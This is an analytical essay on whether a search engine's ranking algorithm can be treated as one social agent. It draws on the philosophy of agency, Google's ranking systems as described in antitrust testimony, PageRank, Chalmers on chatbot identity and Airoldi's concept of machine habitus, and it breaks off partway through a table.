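# Treating a Search Algorithm as a Single Social Agent: Arguments For and Against

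## What it means to call a search algorithm a social agent

People often explain why one web page ranks above another in search results by saying "Google thinks this page is more relevant". They also talk about software this way in formal settings. In the 2024 US Supreme Court case *Moody v. NetChoice*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote of social media feeds that show each user "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like". The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, discusses her phrase in a post on what the First Amendment protects. Some sociologists develop the idea into a theory. In *Machine Habitus*, Airoldi (2021) describes algorithms as "social agents, actively participating in social life".

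Someone who says that Google thinks one page more relevant than another, and means it, makes several claims at once:

- There is one thing, "Google", that does the thinking.
- It has standing tendencies, so that it would put the two pages in the same order for the next person who asked much the same question.
- It has a goal, presumably to put relevant pages first.
- It reasons, in that it gets from facts about the pages to a decision about where to put them.
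- It deals with people, since the order is there to tell the searcher something.

Some of these claims can be true of a thing when others are not. A glass has a standing tendency to shatter but no goal, and a thermostat has something like a goal but doesn't reason. Airoldi's algorithms take part in social life, although he says they have no consciousness. So a researcher who shows that Google's results stay stable from week to week has shown a tendency, but not yet any reasoning. All the other claims, however, depend on the claim that there is one thing to describe, because a tendency or a goal has to belong to something.

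### The terms

An algorithm is a set of steps that turns an input into an output. One review of work on accountability defines algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer". Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, quote that definition and accept it for many purposes, but they think it is misleading for machine learning systems, which take their rules partly from data. Calling such systems instructions suggests that their developers control everything, but the systems respond and interact in ways that the developers may not foresee.

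*Search Engines and Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adopts Alexander Halavais's definition of a search engine as "an information retrieval system that allows for keyword searches of distributed digital text". Programs called spiders crawl the web, a user types a query, and the service returns a list of links. "Search engine" refers to the whole deployed service, including all its programs and data. The ranking system is the part that orders the results. People usually mean the ranking system when they say "the algorithm", but when they say "Google" they may mean the ranking system, the search engine or the company, and often they haven't decided which.

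A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as a glass's tendency to shatter when struck. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C came about. A ranking system is then disposed to put health agencies above blogs for queries about diseases if it would do so whenever someone typed such a query. Philosophers dispute this analysis, but no one in that dispute supposes that a glass needs a mind to be disposed to shatter.

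In the most general sense, an agent is a being that can act. A social agent takes part in relations with others, affects them and is changed by them. Authors differ on whether this requires a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes practical reasoning as "figuring out what to do".

### How much an agent has to have

Defining an agent as something with "the capacity to act" leaves open what counts as acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard account to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this account, a being is an agent if it can act intentionally, which is closely tied to acting for a reason. In the early version, a reason consists of a goal and a belief about how to reach it. For example, someone turns on a light because she wants light and believes the switch will provide it. If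 doing so alerts a burglar she didn't know about, alerting him is also something she did, but only because the same event was intentional under another description, "turning on the light."

Davidson's work also added a causal condition, now part of the standard theory, that the desire and the belief must cause the action in the right way. He imagined a climber who intends to loosen his grip on a rope to rid himself of the man hanging from it. This intention unnerves the climber so much that his hands slip, so it causes the man's fall even though the climber does not let go intentionally.

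These requirements are demanding for a ranking system. It would need a state that works as a desire to put relevant pages first and a state that works as a belief that page A is more relevant than page B, and the two together would have to produce the ordering. The burglar case also applies here. A shop owner whose site drops far down the results may complain that the algorithm ruined her. On the standard account, ruining her counts as the algorithm's action only if it was intentionally doing something else.

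Many philosophers find this too demanding as an account of all agency, partly because it seems to exclude other animals. Davidson himself thought that the relevant attitudes require language and that only humans therefore have them. A less strict view allows several levels of agency. The entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places goal-directed activity, such as a spider's, above involuntary behaviour and below intentional action, with the autonomous acts of self-conscious agents at the top. Someone could place a ranking system at the spider's level and no higher.

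In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues proposed an account of "minimal agency" that doesn't require mental states. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises it as three conditions: the agent is distinct from its environment, it can start actions there by itself, and goals guide its behaviour. The *Agency* entry reports a further requirement, that the agent keep itself alive through its metabolism. Bacteria qualify as agents on this account, but Barandiaran and colleagues concluded that artificial systems do not, even though a ranking system might seem to meet the first three conditions. The difference seems to be whose goal guides the behaviour, since a bacterium's goal is its own continued existence and a ranking system's objective is whatever its makers gave it.

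Writers on computing mostly require less of an agent. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) reports that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders ask for interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines a rational agent as one that selects the action expected to do best on its performance measure, given its inputs and its built-in knowledge. The simplest agents in their scheme follow fixed rules of the form "in this condition, do that", and *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) points out that some approaches in AI count thermostats as agents. A ranking system is plainly an agent in this sense, since it takes a query as input and its action is to return an ordered list. But because the term also covers thermostats, applying it to a ranking system tells us very little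 about the system.

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) argues that the word is used too loosely. It proposes that an agent must have lasting, measurable effects on its environment, goals that adapt to circumstances, and an awareness of its state that persists between interactions. A ranking system that treated each query afresh would fail the last condition, while one that stored clicks and used them to reorder later results might meet it.

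In 2023, Chan and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree rather than setting a threshold. In their account, a system is more agentic if its operators need to specify less about how to reach a goal, if it affects the world with less human involvement, if it acts more as if it were built for a measurable objective, and if it plans further ahead. Their example of low agency is a search engine. A person who uses one to compile a literature review still types the queries, picks and reads the papers, and writes the review, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic. The example fits less well when a search engine shows an answer written by a language model with or in place of links, because the engine then does some of the compiling.

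Sociologists, however, usually contrast agency with social structure, the standing arrangements that limit what people can do, and ask how each shapes the other. Airoldi's use of "social agent" draws on this tradition. In a review of his book, Guilherme Cavalcante Silva notes that Airoldi moves away from debates about consciousness and intelligence and looks at how machines take part in society. A philosopher who says that algorithms have no beliefs therefore does not contradict him. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) similarly warns software engineers that "agentic" as a technical term differs from agency in philosophy and ethics.

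### Literal, as-if, or just a way of talking

Suppose a woman searches for "flu symptoms", sees a health agency's page above a blog, and says that Google thinks the agency's page is more relevant. She may be speaking figuratively and mean only that the page ranks higher. She may hold the as-if reading, that describing the ranking system as a thinker helps explain or predict what it does, whether or not it thinks. Or she may hold the literal reading, that the system is an agent with a view about the two pages.

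What she does next could show that she means more than a figure of speech, though it wouldn't be evidence about Google itself. If she predicts that the agency will also come first for "signs of influenza" because the two queries mean the same thing, she is using her sentence to do more than report the order of the results.

In its simplest form, which *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the as-if reading allows that a thermostat may have no desires. The question is only whether it is useful to treat it as if it had. For a search algorithm, the as-if reading fails if the predictions based on it fail, for example because a trivial rewording of the query reverses the order of the results. Talk of what the algorithm thinks also adds nothing if a plainer description, such as "pages with more links from other sites come first", predicts all the same cases.

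What would count against the literal reading depends on what it takes to have a belief. Realists require the right internal states with the right contents. If engineers inspected the ranking system and found that the agency's page came first because a rule lifts every address on a fixed list, a realist would deny that a belief about the page's relevance put it there, however accurate the as-if predictions had been. Dennett would not need to look inside, because he counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" when treated as having beliefs and desires as an intentional system by definition. On his view, failed predictions count against both the as-if and the literal readings, so the two nearly coincide. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, works in Dennett's spirit but expects many people to object that this view makes agency too dependent on the interpreter. Predictive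 success therefore supports the as-if reading directly, but it supports the literal one only with a further premise about what beliefs are.

A ranking system is only code, but this popular objection is not enough to rule out agency. List, following Dennett, answers that human beings consist of mindless cells, so a whole can be an agent even if its parts are mechanical. People also popularly argue for agency on the grounds that it feels natural to say "Google thinks". That feeling is poor evidence, because people readily see desires and intentions even in animated shapes, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944.

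### Two meanings of "practical reason"

The most serious ambiguity in this subject is in the term "practical reason". Airoldi takes his use of it from the sociology of Pierre Bourdieu, who held that people acquire lasting dispositions, which he called habitus, from their social surroundings. These dispositions give a person a practical sense, a trained feel for what to do. Craig Calhoun's chapter *Pierre Bourdieu* explains this with basketball. A professional has taken a million free throws before he steps to the line. A good player also knows when to shoot, and if he stopped to deliberate, he would probably miss the moment.

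Airoldi applies this to machines. He writes that machine learning systems "acquire a sort of 'practical reason'" by training on data. Malte Rödl quotes the phrase in his review of the book and connects it with a general sense of what is relevant. Airoldi also says that machines "have no consciousness or meaningful understanding of reality", so he is not claiming that they deliberate.

Philosophers also use "practical reason" to mean deliberation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* defines it as the human capacity for settling, through reflection, the question of what one is to do. A person considers several actions she could take but hasn't yet, and weighs the reasons for and against each from her own point of view. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning ends in a belief about what she ought to do, in an intention, or in the action. According to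 the entry, all sides should accept that practical reason includes some capacity to change one's intentions. Practical reason can also fail, as when somebody judges that she should get back to work but reads her mystery novel for another hour.

When a ranking system trained on years of clicks puts sensible pages at the top for a query that nobody has typed before, it has extended old patterns to a new case. That is good evidence of a trained feel in Bourdieu's sense, or of a machine counterpart to it. It isn't evidence of deliberation, because a program that computed a score for each page and sorted by score would produce the same list. To show deliberation, an investigator would need to find alternatives that the system compares as possible actions, considerations that count for or against them, and something like an intention that results.

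Some philosophers explain skilled activity, such as driving or jazz improvisation, by dispositions and direct guidance from the situation, without mental representations. Defenders of the standard account of agency reply that such skill normally serves longer-term goals and intentions, as a basketball player's feel for the shot serves his intention to win. If they are right, a ranking system's trained ability to rank results would count as intentional agency only if it served an intention, and the obvious candidates are the intentions of engineers and managers.

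### What depends on the answer

How people explain a search algorithm's results depends on whether they treat it as an agent. List contrasts intentional explanations, which show an agent making intelligible choices, with the explanations physicists give for how planets move or heat spreads. A site owner whose page has dropped can ask what Google wants from her, or which input to the ranking changed and who at the company changed it. Both questions may be worth asking, but she would need different evidence to answer each.

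Describing a search algorithm as an agent can also affect how much people trust it. The encyclopedia's entry on search engines calls them gatekeepers of knowledge that "make decisions" about what to show, and stresses how much users depend on them for accurate information. A reader who hears "Google thinks" may take a high ranking for a considered opinion of the page. If the ranking only reflects what earlier users clicked, it is evidence that they clicked on the page, and perhaps of little else. People also trust machines without first settling whether they are agents. Chan and colleagues cite a study of emergencies in which people followed robots into further danger, which they explain by people's belief that capable designers were behind the robots' behaviour.

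Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system an agent does not shift responsibility away from the humans behind it. They cite critics who call AI agency a myth that masks human agency. US courts face a related question about whose choice an algorithm's output is, so far mostly in cases about social media feeds. In the passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, Barrett reasoned that if people decide to remove certain posts and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice and the First Amendment protects that choice. She was less sure about a feed based on what the algorithm "thinks" users will like. Illinois later argued in a suit against TikTok that the company's recommendations express nothing, because the algorithm serves only to keep users engaged, whatever the subject matter. The Harvard JOLT Digest reports that the state got past TikTok's motion to dismiss.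 At that stage a court takes the facts in the complaint as true, so it did not have to decide whether Illinois had described the algorithm correctly.

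## What counts as one algorithm in a working search engine

Anyone who says that Google thinks one page is more relevant than another needs "Google" to refer to something. The best public evidence on what that could be comes from the US government's antitrust case against the company. On 18 October 2023, Pandu Nayak, the vice president who ran Google's search quality team, testified for a day about how ranking works. Google's lawyer questioned him in the morning (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24*, 2023), and a government lawyer cross-examined him after lunch (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Nayak had some reason to play down click data, since the government argued that Google's large store of it shut out rivals. But he was under oath, and the government's lawyer could question him about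 internal documents.

### One query, from the crawl to the results page

One of those documents, a 2014 Google newsletter, gives the example of "norton pub". People who typed it on a desktop computer meant the publishing company, while people who typed it on a phone wanted a pub named Norton. Suppose a woman types it on her phone in Rochester, New York, which has such a pub.

Most of the work is done before she types anything. Programs have crawled the web's trillions of pages and copied part of them into an index of hundreds of billions of documents. Like a book's index, it lists the pages on which each word occurs. Google's engineers have to decide how to keep spam out. They also have to decide how often to revisit each page, because CNN's home page changes about every 15 minutes and an old blog post may never change. If the pub's website isn't in the index, no later step can add it to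 her results.

While she types, autocomplete suggests ways to finish the query. It draws mainly on other people's searches, with adjustments for language and place, and it ranks possible queries, not pages. Other software then interprets the query she sends, correcting spelling and sometimes allowing for other mistakes. Nayak's first project at Google dealt with queries like "NBC survivor", from people who had forgotten that *Survivor* was on CBS. Google ran a second search for "CBS survivor" and inserted those results among the others.

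The next step is retrieval. The index entry for a word is its postings list, and the software scans the lists for "norton" and "pub" and keeps the pages that are on both. The lists are too long to scan in full, so Google sorts them to put pages likely to be good near the start, and stops once it has tens of thousands of pages. It uses separate techniques to add businesses near the searcher. RankEmbed, a deep learning system, adds more pages. It represents queries and documents as points in a high-dimensional space, where a document lies close to the queries it is relevant to, and then collects the documents near the new query's point.

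Ranking proper starts with a scoring step that takes little computation and cuts the tens of thousands of pages to several hundred. A more demanding step then puts those in order. Each score combines many signals, such as the words on the page, the text of links pointing to it, its freshness, its quality and its distance from the searcher. Navboost, one of the older signals, records which results people clicked after past queries. It covers the last 13 months, down from 18 before 2017. Google "slices" Navboost into separate datasets by place and type of device. The newsletter shows why place matters. Among mobile users, the first and third most clicked results for "norton pub" were about the pub in Rochester, which is useful to this searcher but to few people outside her city.

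Learned models then adjust the scores near the top:

- RankBrain, which Google launched in 2015, rescores only the best 20 or 30 documents because it is expensive to run. It treats a query as a bag of words, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" look the same to it.
- DeepRank uses BERT, a language model that takes account of word order and context. For the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", it brought up a page on whether a friend can collect a prescription, where the older system had offered one on filling prescriptions.
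- RankEmbed, in a later version that also uses BERT, contributes to ranking as well as retrieval.

Google trains RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed on clicks and queries and on scores from human raters. RankBrain uses a few months of search logs, DeepRank uses a little more than half as much, and RankEmbed uses a small fraction of what DeepRank uses.

The list of web links is only part of the page. Tangram, a system that Google used to call Tetris, adds the maps, sports scores and information panels. One of its inputs is Glue, the counterpart of Navboost for everything other than web links. According to a trial exhibit reproduced in Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, Glue combines clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes into one measure for comparing links with these other features. Past activity may also alter the results for a searcher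 who is signed in and allows it. The advertisements come from a separate auction, which weighs advertisers' bids together with predictions about clicks and quality. Unlike the ranking of unpaid links, the auction sets prices. In his August 2024 opinion, which found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta described how the company had adjusted the auction to raise those prices.

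### How an AI-written answer gets onto the page

When Nayak testified, AI-written answers were an experiment under a different vice president, Liz Reid. Google made them a regular feature in the United States in May 2024 as AI Overviews. In 2025 it added AI Mode, where people can ask follow-up questions.

Producing such an answer takes more steps. The search engine first determines whether the query should get one. It retrieves pages, sometimes after splitting the question into several related queries, and passes text from them to a language model along with the question. The model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing the probability of every possible next token given all the text before it. Finally, the engine adds links to pages that support the reply.

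The answer may draw on different pages from those at the top of the list of links. In his September 2025 opinion on remedies, Mehta wrote that Google grounds its Gemini language models with a technology called FastSearch, which uses RankEmbed's signals to produce a short ranked list quickly. FastSearch retrieves fewer documents than the main search engine, and its results are lower in quality. If an answer based on such a list draws on one page and the first link leads to another, there may be no fact about which page "Google" considers more relevant, because two different processes produced the rankings.

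As of August 2026, Google's guide to its ranking systems describes current systems under 17 headings, including RankBrain, BERT, spam detection and "freshness systems". It has no entry for autocomplete, advertising or AI-written answers. It also omits Navboost, which Nayak called a core system, but Google presents the guide as covering only its more notable systems, so the omission doesn't show that Google has dropped Navboost. According to the guide, Google uses MUM, a larger language model, for particular applications and not for general ranking. Google's phrase "our ranking systems" therefore refers to several systems and excludes much of what a searcher sees.

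### PageRank, where there was one formula to point to

It was once easier to say what the algorithm was. In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it. A link counts for more if the page it comes from has a high score itself and few other links. For a page *p*:

PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × the sum of PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*) over all pages *q* that link to *p*

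Here *N* is the number of pages, *L*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, and *d* is a damping factor, usually 0.85. (The 1998 paper left out the division by *N*, a step that makes the scores add up to 1.) If a person followed a random link 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page, a page's score would be the share of time they spent on it in the long run.

Take a web of three pages, in which A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Since 0.15/3 is 0.05 and A splits its score between two links, the equations are:

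- PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)
- PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.425 × PR(A)
- PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.425 × PR(A) + 0.85 × PR(B)

Substituting the second equation into the third gives PR(C) = 0.0925 + 0.78625 × PR(A). Substituting that into the first equation gives PR(A) ≈ 0.388, so PR(B) ≈ 0.215 and PR(C) ≈ 0.397.

The formula includes neither the query nor the reader, so C's score exceeds A's by the same margin for every reader, whether they are looking for flu symptoms or a pub. A high PageRank therefore can't amount to a view that the page is relevant to a reader's question, and even in 1998 Google had to combine it with a score for how well the words matched. According to Google's guide, PageRank has "evolved a lot" and is still part of the core ranking systems. Nayak added that Google has in the past sorted postings lists by PageRank, in which case it also influenced which pages were scored by later signals.

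### Many signals and one order

During the morning session, Mehta asked how the learned models fit together and whether one replaces another. Nayak replied that Google uses their outputs as "additional signals" in a ranking function that engineers understand, rather than letting the models determine the whole ranking. The function balances these outputs against each other and against signals such as page quality. According to Search Engine Land, Nayak said under cross-examination that relying entirely on deep learning would be "risky" because the result would be very hard to control.

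The signals can conflict. Nayak testified that page quality is "a little anticorrelated with clicks". When Google improves page quality at the margin, the results of its live experiments tend to get worse, partly because people like clicking on clickbait. A system whose components conflict in this way may not prefer anything.

A small example, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on voting in the eighteenth century, shows the difficulty. Suppose three signals rank pages X, Y and Z as follows:

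- Signal 1: X, Y, Z
- Signal 2: Y, Z, X
- Signal 3: Z, X, Y

Two signals out of three put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X. Each signal has a perfectly good order, but the majority goes round in a circle. A search engine can't display a circle, so it adds up scores instead. Say that a page gets 2 points from a signal that ranks it first, 1 for second and 0 for third, and that each signal has a weight. With equal weights all three pages tie. With unequal weights they don't:

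| Weights of signals 1, 2, 3 | X | Y | Z | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | X, Y, Z |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Y, Z, X |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | Z, X, Y |

The signals are the same in every row, so the weights determine the winner. Engineers either choose the weights directly or choose the target and data that a learning program uses to set them.

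An ordered list of results is no evidence of a single preference behind it, as this example suggests, because any set of different numbers can be sorted. The example alone doesn't seem to me enough to show that the preference is really the engineers' own. Once the weights are fixed, the system does order pages in a stable way, and a person's sense of what matters also comes from an upbringing she didn't choose.

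Even with fixed weights, the order of two pages can depend on which other pages are available. Google's guide describes a site diversity system that generally limits any one site to two listings among the top results. Suppose three pages from one site, A1, A2 and A3, score highest, and page B from another site comes fourth. The system holds back A3, so B ranks above it. If A1 is deleted from the web, A3 becomes its site's second listing and ranks above B again. So there may be no answer to whether the engine prefers A3 or B when the two are considered alone. A defender of the single-agent view can reasonably reply that the engine's preferences are among whole pages of results and not single links, much as someone choosing a menu may not want three soups. But this reply changes what "Google thinks this page is more relevant" can mean.

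### Five tests of sameness

If no single formula is the algorithm, something else must make its parts count as one algorithm. The obvious candidates are shared code, a shared objective, a shared owner, a shared interface, and continuity from one version to the next. Each should let us sensibly decide whether there is one algorithm or more in ordinary cases, such as an update, two people's personalised results for the same query, and the English and Spanish versions of the service.

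| Test | Before and after an update | Two personalised pages | Two language versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code | Different | Same | Mostly the same |
| Same objective | Usually the same | Same | Same in outline |
| Same owner | Same | Same | Same |
| Same interface | Usually the same | Same | Similar |
| Continuity through updates | Same | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

The strictest test for whether two systems are the same algorithm is whether they run the same code. By that test, every code change creates a new algorithm, and Google changes its code constantly. The test also misses differences in what a system has learned from data. Navboost uses the same code in Rochester and southern California but different click data, so searchers in the two places can get different results for "norton pub". If the data count as part of the algorithm, these searchers are using two algorithms,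 or at least two parts of one. Language doesn't provide a consistent boundary either, because Google trains RankBrain on queries in all the languages it serves but rolls out other features language by language. A MUM-based classifier that detects searches by people in crisis helped Google offer its helpline box in 16 languages.

Live experiments are an even harder case for the code test. Nayak explained that in one kind of experiment, Google interleaves results from two versions of its ranking. The two versions have different code, but the user sees a single list in an order that neither version produced.

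A shared objective works better as a test when the system is updated. Google's main measure of quality is a score for "information satisfaction", based on human raters' judgements, and Nayak said that earlier measures had other names but the same basic idea. But separate systems can easily share an objective. Microsoft's Bing is also designed to return relevant results, and Google has its raters score Bing's results on the same scale, yet nobody thinks Google and Bing are one algorithm. Within Google, the ad auction and the web ranking have different objectives, so by this test more than one algorithm produces the results page.

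Ownership is not a useful test of what counts as one algorithm. It would group Google's search engine with the software behind YouTube and Gmail, and if Google sold the search engine, the buyer would presumably have bought the same algorithm. Whether the company is itself an agent is a separate matter. Interface is not a reliable test either. After Yahoo agreed in 2009 to show results from Bing, one ranking system answered queries for two brands, while a Google results page puts at least a ranking system, an ad auction and a language model behind one search box.

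That leaves continuity, which fits how people talk about "the Google algorithm" over the years. Google (2022) made the idea official by announcing that it would distinguish ranking "systems" from "updates" to them. Search Engine Roundtable quotes Danny Sullivan, then Google's search spokesman, as saying that a "helpful content update" would now be an update to the "helpful content system". On this usage, a system persists through its updates.

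But the history in Google's guide makes the distinction harder to apply. Google announced Panda, a system for promoting original, high-quality content, in 2011, and it "became part of our core ranking systems in 2015". The same happened to Penguin, a system for fighting link spam, in 2016 and to the helpful content system in March 2024. One can say that Panda survives as part of a larger system, or that it ended in 2015 and a successor took over its function. The guide lists these systems under "Retired systems", which doesn't settle the question. Small updates can also add up to a large change. Until about 2015, Google's engineers mostly wrote ranking functions by hand, on the principle that they should understand in detail how the system worked. A chain of updates connects those functions with today's learned models, but a site owner who had studied the old functions would not know what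 to expect from the new models.

Continuity can also show only that a later system is the same as an earlier one, not how many systems exist at one time. The English and Spanish services may have come from the same code and still be separate systems now.

None of the five works alone. I think the best candidate for a single algorithm combines two of them over a limited period: the ranking function that is running now, with its current data, for as long as changes to it are small. It is unified because one function combines the signals and produces one ordering. It is also narrower than what most people mean by "Google", since it excludes the ads, autocomplete and the AI-written answer, and it may have to be narrowed further to one country and one kind of device. A researcher who attributes a disposition to it should say which queries, places and weeks she sampled. People can still talk about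 Google's algorithm across twenty years, but that is more like talking about a newspaper's editorial line under several editors.

### Weights, running instance or conversation

Philosophers have recently faced a similar puzzle about chatbots. David Chalmers asks what a user is talking to in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He holds that it is a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", and he tries to identify the entity that has them.

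*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the candidates Chalmers considers. The first is the model, meaning the architecture and its weights, the numbers set by training. Chalmers rejects it because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. The second is a physical instance, some particular hardware running the model. But a single conversation may go to a server in New York for one reply and to one in Texas for the next, while each server handles many conversations at once. The third is a virtual instance, the model running on one conversation, on whatever hardware. Because a service can switch models halfway through a conversation, Chalmers settles on a fourth candidate, the thread, which is a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation so far from the one before.

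Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. The model computes each token in a separate pass, and he argues that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one pass with the next. He thinks this is too little for a persisting subject, so he calls the character a user seems to be talking to a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over, because the model stores intermediate results at each token and later passes use them through its attention mechanism. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, computing what follows the 101st token uses 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. They take this to support the virtual instance, and to count against the thread in cases where the model changes.

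Each candidate has a fairly close counterpart in a search engine. The model corresponds to the code and learned parameters, the physical instance to Google's servers, the virtual instance to the processing of one query, and the thread to a series of searches by one person. But the arguments lead to different conclusions. In a chatbot, what carries over from one step to the next belongs to a single conversation, while in a traditional search engine it is mostly shared across users. The woman's click on the pub's website goes into 13 months of pooled data and may alter what a stranger sees, whereas her own searches are much less connected to one another. Chalmers's objection that a model doesn't change is also weaker here, because Google keeps retraining its rankers and refreshing its index. The standing system is therefore a better candidate in search than the bare model is in chat, and the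 thread is a worse candidate in search than in chat. The thread is a stronger candidate in AI Mode, where a follow-up question depends on the earlier exchange. One service may then contain both a standing ranking system and millions of short-lived conversational threads, and "Google" could refer to either.

Some critics doubt that the search for a location is worthwhile. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, calls this part of Chalmers's paper interesting but ultimately a dead end. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) questions whether one has to begin there. It argues that users who say a reply "sounds like Claude" recognise a character but haven't thereby picked out a level of technical description. Similarly, people who work on search rankings may be right to call a result "typical Google" without knowing which system produced it. That is enough to recognise a style,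 but not to test an explanation. If the typical result disappears next month, an investigator has to find out whether the ranking function changed, the click data changed or an experiment ended, and to do that she needs to specify what she was studying.

Beckmann and Butlin also report a view that it may be correct to count language models at different levels in different contexts, so there need not be one right answer. This seems right to me for search engines, provided that each argument sticks to one level. It would be a mistake to show that the web ranking is stable, note that the AI-written answer addresses people in sentences, and conclude that one thing called Google has both properties.

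### A part that stands for the whole

The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie objects to the word itself. In his 2016 essay *Algorithm* he describes its popular use as a synecdoche, a figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. When people complain about "the algorithm", they mean the procedure together with its goal, its training data, the application around it, the hardware, and the people who build and run it all. The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who did fieldwork among developers of music recommendation systems, found many people continually adjusting the systems and swapping parts in and out. In *Algorithms as Culture* (2017) he argues that people's different practices make an algorithm into different things, rather than giving them different views of one stable object.

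Nayak's testimony fits this picture. The judge needed repeated explanations of how the components related, and the lawyers kept correcting themselves about which system did what. When the government's lawyer suggested that Navboost alone cut the results down to two or three hundred, Nayak disagreed, because many documents have no clicks.

The obvious reply extends List's point about mindless cells to firms. A firm consists of departments, yet we still describe it as wanting to enter a market. This works against arguments based only on the number of components, and Google's several hundred signals are far fewer than the cells in a brain.

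Gillespie's objection is mainly about where the system's boundary lies, not how many parts it has. A person's cells are all inside her, and she can make a decision without anyone outside adjusting how they work together. A firm has rules about who may decide for it, so its members can usually tell the firm's decisions from an employee's opinion. The ranking function partly meets this standard because it combines its signals into one output, but engineers outside it set the balance between those signals, judge the results and replace its parts. A boundary around the software alone therefore leaves out much of what keeps the system working as one thing. Including the engineers and raters may make the whole unified enough to be an agent, but that agent would be an organisation that uses algorithms, so it would be wrong to call it "the algorithm".

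## Machine habitus: the sociological model of the algorithm as a social agent

Airoldi calls ranking software a social agent because it learns from people's clicks and judgements. He argues that society and code shape each other through feedback loops between people and machines. He builds this account on Pierre Bourdieu's theory of how people acquire their habits and tastes.

### Habitus in people

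The Latin word *habitus* translates Aristotle's *hexis*, a settled state of character acquired by practice. Romele and Rodighiero (2020), in *Digital Habitus or Personalization without Personality*, trace Bourdieu's use of the word partly to the art historian Erwin Panofsky, whose book on Gothic architecture Bourdieu translated into French in 1967. In his afterword, Bourdieu wrote that such habits guide an artist even in the acts that seem most original. He later thought that each class or group has its own habitus.

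Bourdieu, as quoted by Cavalcante Silva, defined habitus as "systems of durable, transposable dispositions", meaning that the dispositions last and carry over from one part of life to another. Suppose a woman grew up in a home where money was short and learned to ask what everything was for. Twenty years later she earns well, but she still buys furniture that will last, orders the filling dish and feels out of place in art galleries. Many people from her street share these tastes, though she isn't following a rule and never agreed on the tastes with them. Bourdieu called this a "conductorless orchestration". If she brings up her children the same way, the pattern continues, which is why he described habitus as both a product of social structure and something that produces it.

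Romele and Rodighiero pick out five features of habitus:

- It makes the choices of people in one group resemble each other.
- It shapes what people want as well as what they do, so that they come to want what their position allows them to have.
- It affects how they deal with each other. When a surgeon talks to a cleaner, two social positions meet as well as two individuals.
- It is in the body, in a person's posture, movements and accent.
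- Institutions such as the family and the school pass it on.

At the moment of acting, habitus gives a person practical sense, like the basketball player's feel for the shot.

### Three stages of machine socialisation

Airoldi thinks machine learning systems also acquire dispositions from their social surroundings. Rödl describes the three stages of this process for supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answers.

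First, people design the system for a purpose. Airoldi calls this part *deus in machina* and compares it to a person's genes. In RankBrain, one of Google's learned rankers, this part includes the engineers' decisions about what to predict and which documents to rescore.

The next stage is training on general data, which Airoldi compares to primary socialisation, a child's early upbringing. This training gives systems their "practical reason", a sense of what is relevant. RankBrain gets it from search logs and human raters.

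In the third stage the system adapts to particular users, as people adapt when they start a job or move to a new town. Google Search does this when a signed-in user allows it to personalize results based on her past activity. In Airoldi's scheme, unsupervised systems, which look for patterns without right answers to learn from, go through only the first and third stages.

Airoldi defines machine habitus only in his fourth chapter, as the set of "cultural dispositions and propensities encoded in a machine learning system" by this socialisation through data. He assumes that software can have dispositions, though whether it can is a question for philosophers.

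The stages fit a working search engine only roughly. Navboost, Google's record of past clicks, has separate data for Rochester, and that data is neither general nor personal. Engineers also adjust the balance between signals after training, so the "genes" keep changing while the system is in use.

PageRank, the 1998 formula that scores pages by their links, does not meet the definition of machine habitus because it applies a fixed rule and is not trained. Yet links reflect which pages people thought worth linking to. A site with many links gets a high score, which brings more visitors, some of whom link to it. An algorithm can therefore help reproduce a hierarchy without having a machine habitus. Training adds the ability to extend a pattern to new cases.

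### Four kinds of interaction and four effects

Airoldi classifies the interactions between a system in use and people along two dimensions. *Cultural alignment* is how closely the system's outputs match the way the user, or her society, sees things. *Information asymmetry* is high when the system has a lot of data about a user who may not know what it is for, and low when the user understands the system well or the system has little data about her.

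| | High information asymmetry | Low information asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
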